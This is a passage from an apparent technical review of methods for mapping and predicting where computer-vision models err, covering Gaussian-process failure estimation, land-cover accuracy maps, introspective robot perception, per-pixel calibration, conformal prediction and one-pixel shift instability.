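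The starting map contributed less than the other changes. Removing the second run or the weighting by area made all three scores significantly worse. Replacing the starting map with a prior mean of zero significantly reduced only the overlap with labelled boxes ($p=0.045$). The starting map also helped insertion when the scores without refinement were low. Most of the gain over the older method therefore probably comes from better measurements and averaging. A poor starting map can also misdirect the search. In one photograph of an aeroplane, the RISE map gave high values to the ground, and BOREx then also marked the ground as important.

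More measurements helped up to a point. All three scores improved when Kikuchi and colleagues increased the number of squares from 10 to 50. Going from 80 to 100 made no clear difference to insertion or to overlap with the boxes, and there was only weak evidence of a difference in deletion. The Gaussian process took about nine seconds per image, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

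### From passes and failures to a probability

Many tests return only a pass or a failure, whereas a Gaussian process assumes values that can range over all numbers. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, connect the two with the logit, the logarithm of the odds. The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so they first replace a pass with a small number $\varepsilon$ and a failure with $1-\varepsilon$, then compute

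$$z=\frac1s\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the adjusted outcome and $s$ sets the steepness. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $s=1$, a pass becomes −4.6 and a failure becomes 4.6. The Gaussian process interpolates $z$, and reversing the steps turns the estimate back into a number between 0 and 1.

This construction gives positions far from any test a failure probability of 0.5, because the prior mean of $z$ is zero. That is far too pessimistic for a model that rarely fails. If a tester has one pass and one failure nearby, the construction also places the estimated boundary exactly halfway between them, wherever the real one is. To estimate an error rate over many images, the tester would also need to include noise, because a detector can find one object at a position and miss another at the same position.

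Moss and colleagues alternate between three rules for choosing the next test. The first picks inputs where the Gaussian process is uncertain, the second picks inputs near the predicted boundary, and the third samples from the predicted failures. All three account for how likely each input is to occur in operation. The researchers compared the rules on an artificial problem with two square failure regions and a budget of 90 tests. The table shows how often the tests hit a failure, the relative error in the estimated failure probability, and how much of the input space the final map classified correctly.

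| Rule | Tests that hit a failure | Error in failure probability | Map correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain inputs only | 4.4% | 4.4% | 97.95% |
| Predicted boundary only | 41.1% | 93.7% | 95.98% |
| Predicted failures only | 70.7% | 21.7% | 96.04% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% | 97.77% |

Evenly spread tests on this problem fail about 5% of the time, so a map that predicted no failures anywhere would be correct over about 95% of the space. Searching only for failures found the most failures, but its map was barely better than one that predicted none. Testing where the process was uncertain found few failures but gave a better map and a far better estimate of the failure probability. The combined rule estimated the failure probability most accurately, by a small margin.

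The method's perception test used a neural network that finds runways in images from a simulated aircraft camera. The two inputs were the angle of the landing approach, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. These operating conditions affect how large the runway looks and where it appears in the image, but the resulting map shows the angles and distances at which the detector fails, not the image positions. A tester could instead use the row and column of a pasted object as inputs, but Moss and colleagues did not try this.

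Out of 999 tests, the detector missed the runway in 571. The estimated failure probability in operation was only 0.58%, because the search deliberately chose inputs that were likely to fail. Moss and colleagues corrected for this by averaging over a fine grid of inputs $x_i$:

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

where $p(x_i)$ is how likely the input is in operation and $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 if the map predicts a failure. An error map needs the same correction when a search has chosen the positions, since the raw share of failures mostly reflects where the search looked. The true failure probability of the runway detector is unknown, so the test could not check the estimate. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimate was within 1% of the true value after 999 tests.

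Predictions remain least reliable near the boundary. Booth and Renganathan found that searching for the boundary soon stops improving the map, although the map still places some nearby inputs on the wrong side. They recommend then using the remaining tests on inputs that are likely to occur and whose predicted outcome is most uncertain. Unlike the variance, this uncertainty depends on the responses. If a response above 0.5 counts as a failure, the halfway point in the worked example has a 45% chance of failing, which makes it a good place to test next. Booth and Renganathan's experiments used computer simulations, including airflow around a wing section, and no vision models.

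### Comparisons on satellite images

In land-cover mapping, a classifier labels every pixel of a satellite image as forest, cropland or some other class, and people check the labels at a sample of locations. Researchers have interpolated accuracy maps from such checks and compared them with the actual accuracy. This involves the same problem of estimating errors between checked locations, but the locations are places on the ground in one very large scene, so the maps do not show how a model treats different parts of a camera's frame.

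The local approach counts the errors near each location. *Local characterization of thematic classification accuracy through spatially constrained confusion matrices* (Foody, 2005) did this for a map of crops. Overall accuracy was 84.0%, while local accuracy ranged from 53.33% to 100%, mainly because some crops were harder to classify and grew in particular areas. Getting 8 of 15 labels correct would give 53.33%, so the lowest figure may come from very few checks. With 15 checks, the standard error around 84% is 9 percentage points.

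Smoother methods give nearby checks more weight than distant ones:

$$\hat E(u)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(u)\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i(u)}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the label at checked location $i$ is wrong, and $w_i(u)$ falls with distance from $u$. Geographically weighted regression uses the same kind of weights to fit a separate regression at each location, much as LIME fits a separate linear model around each image. Kriging is the name for Gaussian process interpolation in this field. *Spatial estimation of classification accuracy using indicator kriging* (2016) combines it with a measure of how ambiguous each pixel was to the classifier.

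The most direct comparison, *Mapping per-pixel predicted accuracy of classified remote sensing images* (2017), used 26 blocks of land in the United States, each 10 by 10 kilometres, where people had checked every pixel. The researchers predicted accuracy from a sample of the checks, using constant, linear, Gaussian and logistic functions. They scored each map by how well it ranked correct pixels above incorrect ones. The choice of function made less difference than any other factor they tested, including the number of checks and whether they interpolated each land-cover class separately, which worked better than combining the classes.

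They also tried interpolating between pixels with similar colours instead of pixels close together on the ground. When they combined the classes, colour gave much better predictions. When they treated the classes separately, the two methods were about equal with a small sample, and ground distance was better with a very dense one. Something similar may be true of detectors, whose errors near the border seem to depend partly on what the objects there look like. A tester with few measurements might learn more from objects of the same class and size elsewhere in the frame than from different objects nearby.

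Jiang (2022), in *Pixel Level Classification Confidence for Remote Sensing Imagery*, a preprint without peer review, was more negative and concluded that interpolation has limited practical use. Jiang compared a local error count, a bootstrap method and a geostatistical method with the true confidence on three datasets. All three methods assume that confidence changes smoothly from place to place, which Jiang found was usually untrue. The two studies are compatible, because no choice of interpolation function can recover an abrupt change in accuracy between checked locations. Ebrahimy, Mirbagheri and colleagues (2020), in *Per-pixel land cover accuracy prediction*, instead propose predicting accuracy with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

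Di Biase and colleagues (2025), in *Design-based mapping of errors in remote sensing-based land use/land cover maps*, defend interpolation, using the nearest-value rule. They treat the map of errors as fixed and only the choice of checked locations as random. They prove that the estimate at almost every location becomes correct as the number of checks grows, provided that the checks spread over the whole area. The idea is that any location away from a boundary has a small circle around it in which the labels are either all right or all wrong. Once a check falls inside that circle, the nearest value is correct. If the circle covers a share $c$ of the area, the chance that all $n$ random checks miss it is

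$$(1-c)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero. With a regular grid, the chance is exactly zero once the grid is fine enough.

The proof does not establish how many checks are enough. Di Biase and colleagues simulated the method on a 15-kilometre square in Tuscany, treating an older land-use map as the truth and a newer one as the classifier's output. They placed one random check in each cell of a regular grid. On average, the estimate was wrong at 6.0% of locations with 100 checks and at 1.9% with 10,000. Using 100 times as many checks therefore cut the mistakes only about threefold, presumably because many error patches were small or irregular. The reduction should be about tenfold when the patches have simple outlines and are much larger than the spacing between checks. Even with 10,000 checks, the estimate was almost always wrong at the worst locations, which were along the boundaries.

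When errors are rare and checks are sparse, nearest-value filling can be less accurate than a map that predicts no errors at all. If 5% of the area is wrong and the nearest check is too far away to be informative, the filled map is wrong at $2\times0.05\times0.95=9.5\%$ of locations, while the map that predicts no errors is wrong at 5%. Di Biase and colleagues say that their map of the United States, with one check for every 320 square kilometres, may be useful only as a broad indicator of where errors are common. They give the estimated share of errors for each state, much like an average over an image zone. They have more confidence in their map of Italian forests, which has one check for every 0.25 square kilometres.

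The theorem helps little with a single photograph, because adding positions eventually means testing every pixel. It also does not cover an error map averaged over many images. A land-cover label is either right or wrong, but a detector may find 90% of the objects at a given position. The result of the nearest test is still 0 or 1 however many positions the tester adds, so estimating the detection rate requires averaging several nearby tests.

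## Learning to predict which image regions will cause errors

A map made by repeated queries describes one image that the tester already has. A robot receives new images many times a second and must immediately identify where the vision system is likely to be wrong in each one. Researchers therefore train a second model on the vision system's past errors. This model estimates the error at each position in a new, unlabelled image, while an error map gives only an average over many images. Training the second model requires many known errors, each matched to a location in an image.

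### Labels from a second sensor

In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) collected such errors without human labelling by comparing two sensors on the same robot. The robot, a small wheeled Jackal, detected obstacles with a pair of ordinary cameras. It also carried a Kinect, which measures depth with infrared light, and they treated its readings as correct. Only training requires the Kinect, so other robots can run the finished predictor with cameras alone.

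The software goes through a grid of points on the ground in front of the robot. For each point, it checks whether the cameras find the space within 10 cm free and whether the Kinect does. It then projects the point into the left camera's image, cuts out the 100-pixel-wide patch around it, and labels the patch based on the two readings.

| Cameras | Kinect | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Correctly free |
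| Obstacle | Obstacle | Correctly detected |
| Obstacle | Free | False alarm |
| Free | Obstacle | Missed obstacle |

A convolutional network learns to predict each patch's label. On a new image, it processes overlapping patches in steps of 20 pixels, which produces a coarse map for each kind of error. It runs 20 times on each patch, each time with a different random half of the units in two layers switched off. If the 20 results vary widely, the prediction is uncertain.

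The data came from 1.4 km of indoor and outdoor driving and included 120,000 images and about 6 million patches. The predictor's accuracy, averaged over the four labels, was about 90%, and it rose above 96% when Rabiee and Biswas discarded the 30% of patches with the most uncertain predictions. The robot moved only about 1.2 cm between images, so the patches are much less varied than one might expect from a set of 6 million. The test drives were separate from the training drives, but both sets covered every type of floor, so the result does not show how well the predictor would work in a new kind of place.

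Most of the predicted errors fell into two groups: reflections or glare, and the dark strips at the bottom of walls. Which regions cause errors also depends on the obstacle detector. When Rabiee and Biswas trained a predictor for a second stereo method, it correctly predicted that a reflection on the floor would cause errors in both methods but that a blank wall would cause errors only in the first.

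The reference sensor limits what the predictor can learn. Strong sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the robot could collect outdoor labels only when there was little sun. The training data therefore contains few examples of outdoor glare, although glare is one of the main causes of error.

### Unequal noise in visual tracking

Rabiee and Biswas (2020), in *IV-SLAM*, went a step further and used the predictions to correct the vision system. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) tracks a moving camera and builds a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. The software picks out small distinctive features in each image, such as corners, and matches them with points already on the map. The reprojection error $\epsilon_k$ is the distance in the image between feature $k$ and the place where its map point should appear. The software then chooses the camera positions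 and map points that minimize

$$\sum_k L(r_k),\qquad r_k=\epsilon_k^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}\epsilon_k$$

where $L$ is a loss function and $\Sigma_k$ is the assumed noise. In ORB-SLAM, the widely used system that Rabiee and Biswas modified, $\Sigma_k$ depends only on the scale at which the software found the feature. A sharp window corner and a speck of asphalt can therefore count equally, even though the software locates the corner much more precisely.

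Weighting all features equally wastes information. Suppose two features each give an estimate of the camera's sideways position, with independent errors whose standard deviations are 1 and 5 pixels. The plain average of the two estimates has a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which is worse than using the first feature alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance reduces the standard deviation to 0.98 pixels.

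Errors can also be consistent with each other. The robot's shadow moves with the robot, so features on the shadow's edge make the camera appear to be standing still. If most features lie on the shadow, methods that discard outliers may discard the good features instead.

To learn where the noise is high, Rabiee and Biswas ran ORB-SLAM on recorded drives and calculated the reprojection error of every matched feature. These errors are misleading if the estimated camera position is wrong, so they left out images where that estimate was too far from one based on lidar, a laser depth sensor. For each remaining image, they used a Gaussian process to interpolate the scattered errors into a full map with values between 0 and 1. They then trained a convolutional network to predict this map from the image alone. During training, they ignored areas where the Gaussian process was too uncertain, usually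 because those areas had few features.

The predicted cost $c$ changes the tracking in two ways. First, the software divides the image into cells and takes fewer features from cells with a high total cost. Second, it changes the loss for each feature. The printed formula for this loss jumps at its threshold, presumably by mistake. The standard continuous form, known as the Huber loss, is

$$L(r)=\begin{cases} r & r<\tau\\ 2\sqrt{\tau r}-\tau & r\ge\tau\end{cases}\qquad \tau=7.82\,\frac{1-c}{1+c}$$

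The loss is the usual squared error when a feature's error is below the threshold $\tau$. Above it, the loss grows only linearly with the error, which limits how strongly one feature can pull on the estimated camera position. A feature with a predicted cost of 0.9 has a maximum pull 23% as strong as that of a feature with zero cost. A feature with a high predicted cost but a very small error keeps its full influence.

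The table compares the original and modified systems. KITTI is a set of driving recordings, and EuRoC is a set of drone flight recordings. Rabiee and Biswas collected the other two datasets to include glare, shadows and moving objects. A failure means the software lost track of the camera's position.

| Test | Position error, ORB-SLAM | Position error, IV-SLAM | Distance between failures, ORB-SLAM | Distance between failures, IV-SLAM |
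|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.77% | 0.77% | No failures | No failures |
| EuRoC | 5.64% | 4.74% | One failure | One failure |
| Robot on a campus | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |
| Simulated car | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |

The predictor helped most where the images were difficult. On EuRoC, 71% of the average improvement came from one of the 11 flights, and IV-SLAM did worse than ORB-SLAM on four others. The campus result looks large but is based on few failures. The test used only part of the roughly 7 km of driving, and even the full 7 km would correspond to about 20 failures for ORB-SLAM and 11 for IV-SLAM at the reported distances between failures.

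Rejecting unreliable features can also cause failures. On two of the simulated drives, IV-SLAM lost track more often than ORB-SLAM because the car turned fast and few features matched from one image to the next. IV-SLAM rejected the features on the asphalt and found nothing to replace them. ORB-SLAM kept them and continued to track the car, but with large errors.

### How a predictor does in a new environment

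Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, combined the two systems into a general framework. The framework gets its training labels from two sources. One is a better sensor, like the Kinect, or a slower and more accurate algorithm run on the recordings afterwards. The other is consistency over time. As the robot moves, it gathers more evidence about a scene, so its later estimate of that scene is usually better than its first. The difference between the two estimates approximates the error in the first.

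Rabiee and Biswas also tested a predictor of failures in GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from two cameras. They trained both GA-Net and the predictor in a simulated city, then tested them on new drives there and in a simulated neighbourhood that was absent from training. They counted a pixel as a failure if its estimated depth was wrong by more than a metre. They compared the predictor with an ensemble, which trains three copies of GA-Net and treats disagreement between them as a warning of failure.

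The published precision and recall are averages over two classes, failures and correct pixels, so a method that flags almost nothing still gets a recall of 0.5. The next table gives approximate figures for failures alone, calculated from those averages.

| Method | Environment | Failures caught | Flagged pixels that were failures | Correct pixels flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | City | 80% | 27% | 5% |
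| Predictor | Neighbourhood | 74% | 25% | 11% |
| Ensemble | City | 74% | 34% | 4% |
| Ensemble | Neighbourhood | 72% | 36% | 6% |

The predictor still caught most failures in the neighbourhood, but its false-alarm rate doubled. Its published F1 score, which combines precision and recall, understates the change, falling only from 0.687 to 0.652. Failures were more common in the neighbourhood, at about 4.7% of pixels compared with 2.5% in the city, which alone should have made a larger share of the alarms correct. If the predictor had kept its detection and false-alarm rates from the city, about 42% of the pixels it flagged in the neighbourhood would have been failures, instead of 25%.

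The ensemble had a higher F1 score in both places (0.720), but the predictor did better on a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The predictor's main advantage is speed, taking 17 milliseconds per image compared with 245 for the ensemble. Averaging three predictors did not reduce the loss of accuracy in the neighbourhood.

Both environments came from the same simulator, so real changes of camera, season or building could be harder. Rabiee and Biswas intend for robots to keep collecting labels wherever they work, so the predictor could train on data from each new environment. But the robots would need a reference sensor or a reliable later estimate in each place to produce those labels. Developers also have to update the predictor whenever they retrain the vision system, since the system's errors may have changed.

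### Errors that follow content and errors that follow position

A predictor that uses image content can detect causes of error that move around the frame. Suppose reflections cover a random 5% of the floor in each image and always cause errors. An error map would show a 5% error rate at every floor position, so the robot couldn't use it to locate the reflections in the current image. A predictor that recognizes reflections could mark them. It could also learn to detect pedestrians, lens flare and the robot's own shadow, because they look different from their surroundings.

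Position alone is enough to predict errors when their cause stays in one place in the frame. The traffic light detector of Alsallakh and colleagues missed small lights in a fixed band near the top of the image. IVOA's predictor receives each patch without its coordinates, so it could not have learned to distinguish a light inside the band from an identical-looking one outside it. IV-SLAM's network processes the whole image and might infer position from its padding, as ResNet-18 did when it distinguished two locations far from the edge.

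The choice also depends on how the images are taken. With a fixed camera, or with medical scans aligned to a common template, each position shows much the same thing every time, so coordinates already provide a good deal of information about content. This isn't true of a handheld camera. A tester can train one predictor on coordinates and another on coordinates plus the image, then compare them on new recordings. If including the image doesn't improve the predictions, the error map is enough, and it needs far less data.

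### A separate confidence correction for each pixel

A segmentation network already gives a confidence for each pixel's label. If these confidences were calibrated, 70% of the pixels with a confidence of 70% would have the right label, and the confidence map would show where errors are likely. But segmentation networks are usually overconfident, especially near object boundaries.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the class scores by a positive number $T$ before the softmax. With two classes whose scores differ by 4, the confidence is 98% at $T=1$, 88% at $T=2$ and 73% at $T=4$. The labels stay the same because the division doesn't change which class has the highest score.

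A single temperature cannot correct a boundary and an interior that need different amounts of correction. Ding, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration*, therefore trained a convolutional network to predict a temperature $T(u)$ for each pixel from the image and the class scores:

$$p_c(u)=\frac{e^{s_c(u)/T(u)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(u)/T(u)}}$$

The table shows the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for photographs from COCO and for brain scans. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after pixels are grouped by confidence. "Worst patch" is the highest error among ten random patches of each image, averaged over the images.

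| Correction | COCO: objects | Boundaries | Worst patch | Brain scans: structures | Boundaries | Worst patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 24.4 | 33.1 | 5.6 | 14.5 | 10.2 |
| One temperature | 12.5 | 15.7 | 29.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| One per image | 11.9 | 16.4 | 28.9 | 1.5 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| One per pixel | 10.0 | 13.4 | 24.3 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

On COCO, a single temperature greatly reduced calibration error at the boundaries but left the overall error unchanged, so it probably increased the error in the interiors. Local temperatures reduced both the boundary and overall errors, yet in the worst patch confidence still differed from accuracy by 24 points. The brain scans were much easier to correct, perhaps because Ding and colleagues had aligned them to a common template. On street scenes, the overall error was only slightly lower with local temperatures than with a single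 one (3.40 against 3.45).

Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, identified a flaw in this method. Adding the same constant to every class score at a pixel does not change the probabilities, so scores of 5 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 105 and 101. But Ding and colleagues' network takes the raw scores as input, so it may predict different temperatures for the two. Kirscher and colleagues' maps of real segmentation outputs show that this constant varies across the image, so the correction can vary for reasons unrelated to the probabilities. They propose giving the network the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Across several calibration methods, versions without this flaw were usually better calibrated, including on artificially degraded images.

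### What a coverage guarantee promises

Temperature scaling comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction offers one by returning a set of labels for each pixel instead of a single label. The user chooses an error rate $\alpha$, and the set $C(X)$ satisfies

$$\Pr[Y\in C(X)]\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $Y$ is the true label. To build the sets, the tester runs the model on $n$ labelled calibration examples and gives each a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the true label. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score at rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. With 100 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 91st. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new example contains every label to which the model gives at least 20% confidence. A set with several labels warns the user that the model is unsure.

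The proof requires the new example to come from the same source as the calibration examples, and the probability is an average over all such examples. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Brunekreef, Marcus and colleagues, 2023) examines what this means for segmentation. The tester can pool all pixels to get one threshold for the whole image, but average coverage of 90% could then mean 94.4% over nine tenths of the image and 50% over the remaining tenth. The tester can instead calculate a separate threshold for each pixel position, but 100 photographs then provide only 100 scores per position, and coverage at a position typically differs from the target by about 3 percentage points through chance alone.

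Kandinsky calibration is a compromise that pools positions with similar score distributions. When the task was to find people in 20,000 COCO photographs, these groups formed rough rings around the centre of the image, like those in Kandinsky's paintings. Brunekreef and colleagues attribute the rings to people appearing less often near the border and probably being harder to identify there. The groups become noisy when there is little data, so two versions of the method require them to be rings from the start.

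The table gives the coverage error averaged over all positions. This error measures the gap between target and actual coverage at 20 levels. The pancreas task uses slices of CT scans.

| Threshold | COCO, 20,000 images | COCO, 100 images | Pancreas, 77 patients | Pancreas, 27 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per position | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.217 | 0.249 |
| One for the whole image | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.177 | 0.175 |
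| Groups found from the data | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.145 | 0.168 |
| Rings, genetic search | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| Rings, Fourier curves | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.152 | 0.165 |

A single threshold has almost the same error with 100 photographs as with 20,000, because it treats unlike positions alike and more data cannot correct that. A separate threshold for each position suffers from having too few scores, and its error falls by more than half with the larger set. Ring-based thresholds do nearly as well with 100 photographs as with 20,000, but they suit this task because photographers tend to centre people. They helped less with the pancreas, where the coverage error stayed above 0.14 for every method.

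These thresholds depend only on position, so coverage can still fail for particular content. Suppose glare affects a given position in one image out of ten. Coverage there could be 95% without glare and 45% with it, and still average the guaranteed 90%. The guarantee also lapses if the images come from a different source than the calibration images. A hospital that installs a new scanner needs new calibration scans, and the pancreas results suggest that a few dozen patients would be too few to get accurate coverage at every position.

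## Where local and smooth approximations break down

Interpolation assumes that a model responds similarly at neighbouring positions, and a linear surrogate assumes that the effects of separate regions add up. Vision models can violate both assumptions badly. In one test of an older classifier, moving each image by one pixel changed the predicted label for 29% of them.

### One-pixel shifts

The cause is aliasing in layers with a stride above 1. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, illustrate this with a unit that responds only when a particular part, such as an eye, is exactly at the centre of its receptive field. At a stride of 1, shifting the image moves the response to another cell, but at a stride of 2 the layer keeps only the even positions, so the response is lost whenever the eye is on an odd pixel.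 Averaging over the whole feature map can't recover it.

Strides multiply from layer to layer, so five layers with a stride of 2 produce a final grid with one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction. Ignoring border effects, only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts, are guaranteed to move the features without otherwise changing them.

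Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a square out of each photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then repeated this with the square moved one pixel diagonally. ResNet-50 changed its label for 6% of the images in one software package's version of the network and 14% in another's. In a second test, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black frame and moved it by one pixel. The rates rose to 20% and 29%. The network's confidence in its original label changed by about 9 percentage points on average, so not all of the label changes came from images where two labels were nearly tied.

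Later models are more stable, but not completely stable. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, took 224-pixel crops from 256-pixel photographs and moved the crop, as if the camera had turned slightly. They used 1,000 photographs in which the main object stays inside every crop. The table shows how often a random shift and the worst available shift changed the output. ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network, and AFC is a smaller one with filters that suppress aliasing.

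| Model | Label, random 1-pixel shift | Label, worst 1-pixel shift | Label, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Most similar image, worst 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

Shifman and Weiss emphasize the last column, the source of their headline figure of about 40%. For that column, they searched 1,300 images of the same class for the one whose features were most similar to the test image's, and checked whether the shift changed the match. With so many close candidates, a tiny change in the features can change which image is the closest match. The label columns are better evidence about classification errors, and DINOv2 does far better on them than you would expect from the 40% figure.

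Vision transformers have a similar problem, because cutting an image into patches samples it with a stride of one patch. In Shifman and Weiss's examples, DINOv2's confidence in the correct label oscillates as the crop moves sideways, and they attribute this oscillation to the patches.

A tester can miss this oscillation by moving the object in steps that are a multiple of the patch width. If the patches are 16 pixels wide and the steps are 16 or 32 pixels, the object lands in the same position on the patch grid every time, and the map looks smooth however strongly the response varies in between. Steps of 15 or 17 pixels avoid this because they shift the object relative to the patches each time.

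### What anti-aliasing can and cannot fix

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. This works in a purely linear system, but networks also contain nonlinear steps. In a small example from Azulay and Weiss, a row with a single bright pixel is blurred with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and every second value is kept. Depending on the pixel's position, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so an average over the row would not reveal the shift. But a unit that responds only to values above 5 is inactive in the first case and active in the second.

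Networks with blurring before each strided layer still changed their label about 15% of the time in the test with shrunken photographs. Removing the strides altogether solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on the small CIFAR10 photographs, and its output did not depend on position at all, while its accuracy was similar to the ordinary version's. For larger images, computing every layer at full resolution takes too much computation to be practical.

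*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) applied anti-aliasing throughout a transformer. The model computes each nonlinear step at a higher resolution and filters the result before lowering the resolution again. It also uses a form of attention whose weights stay the same when the image shifts. Under random shifts by whole pixels, the larger of the paper's two models predicted the same label 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the ordinary version, and its accuracy was almost unchanged (81.8% compared with 82.0%). Half-pixel shifts gave nearly the same result.

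In those tests, pixels that left the frame on one side reappeared on the other, which doesn't happen with a real camera. With realistic shifts, the model was still more robust than the others in the comparison, but its accuracy fell as the shifts grew. Training took 487 hours, compared with 69 hours for the ordinary version on the same machine.

A less demanding remedy is to control what the network receives. Shifman and Weiss score every 140-pixel crop of the image with a fixed filter and classify only the highest-scoring one. After a one-pixel shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. With this method, DINOv2's rate of label changes under the worst one-pixel shift fell from 6.6% to about 1.3%, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%. But anyone interpolating a map faces a different kind of roughness, because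 the output stays constant over small shifts and can then jump when a different crop scores highest.

Another option is to average a model's outputs across different offsets of the patch grid. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, did this with four offsets for models that label every pixel, realigning the outputs before averaging them. On the Cityscapes street scenes, a model based on DINOv3 improved from 52.9% to 53.5% average overlap with the true regions, at four times the running time. Averaging over four ordinary shifts gave 53.2%, and sixteen offsets were hardly better than four. The gain was one to two points near object boundaries.

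A tester can use the same method to make a measurement more stable, by averaging the response at each position over a few small offsets. The averaged map is easier to interpolate, but it no longer describes what the model does with any single image. If a car's model misses a pedestrian in one frame, it doesn't help that the model would have detected her at three neighbouring offsets, unless the car's software also runs the model at those offsets.

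### Regions that matter only together

The example of the two interchangeable ears showed how a linear surrogate can go wrong when effects aren't additive. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) devised a test of how common such cases are in real networks.

They started from BagNet, a classifier that they built to be additive. It scores each small patch of the image separately and averages the scores. If $\delta_i$ are changes to separate parts of the image, further apart than the width of a patch, BagNet's class score satisfies

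$$s(x)-s\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big[s(x)-s(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

To BagNet, five loose wheels are therefore stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a complete bicycle with two.

For other networks, the effect of masking several regions together can differ from the sum of the effects of masking each one alone, and the difference measures how much the regions interact. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which masks about a quarter of the image. They masked the chosen squares both all together and one at a time, then correlated the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

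The correlation may overstate how additive networks are. If the joint effect were always exactly half the sum of the single effects, the correlation would be perfect, but a linear surrogate built from the single effects would predict twice the true drop. Interactions can also cancel in the total when one pair of regions duplicates evidence and another pair works only in combination. The masked squares also never touched, so the test provides little evidence about adjacent parts of an object.

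Additivity is thus a reasonable first guess for distant regions in an older, shallower network. It is a weaker guess for transformers, which the study did not include, because their attention connects all patches directly.

### Effects far from the change

Most maps record what happens to one object or one class, which can be too narrow. When Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a pasted elephant around a photograph of a living room, they changed no pixel outside the elephant, but the detector stopped detecting the cup and the book and relabelled a chair as a couch. In another photograph, a pasted bear caused it to report a kite, a knife or a mobile phone that it had not reported before, depending on the bear's position.

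An elephant in an image can affect the detection of a distant cup because the unit that scores the cup can have a receptive field large enough to include the elephant. Duplicate removal probably doesn't explain this effect when the objects are far apart, because it compares only overlapping boxes.

Long-range effects also make an error map harder to interpret. The map records a missed cup at the cup's position, although the cause may be an elephant on the other side of the image. More data from the cup's position would confirm the failure but not explain it. So when testers alter a region, they should record the scores of every object in the image. This takes no extra runs and gives a separate sensitivity map for each object.

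The effects may be much weaker in ordinary scenes, because a pasted elephant has unnatural edges and is out of place in a living room. But information about an object travels far across the image even without pasting, since Karjauv's transformers predicted an object's class from background cells in unaltered photographs. Only a network with small receptive fields, such as BagNet, rules out distant effects by design.

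### How small the linear regions are

A gradient describes the model exactly only where the model is linear. Many convolutional networks consist of linear steps and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is one linear function. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) defines the linear regions of such a network as the parts of input space where this holds.

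*Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* gives a formula for the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest boundary. For this 2023 paper, each unit $z$ has a threshold $b_z$ at which it switches, and

$$\text{distance}(x)=\min_{z}\frac{|z(x)-b_z|}{\lVert\nabla z(x)\rVert}$$

The score for the two ears, $\min(1,a+b)$, equals $1-\max(0,\,1-a-b)$, so it needs only one unit. With both ears fully visible, that unit's input is −1 and its gradient has length $\sqrt2$. Its threshold is 0, so the boundary is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ away. Fading both ears to half visibility reaches that boundary, and fading them further lowers the score.

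Real networks have many more units. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units, while the average number of regions along a straight line grows in proportion to it. ResNet-50 computes about 9.6 million ReLU outputs for a 224-pixel image, so covering a square probably crosses a great many boundaries. But the theorem gives only the rate at which the distance shrinks, not the distance itself, and it applies to untrained networks. The paper also conjectures that the number of regions stays far below the theoretical maximum after training.

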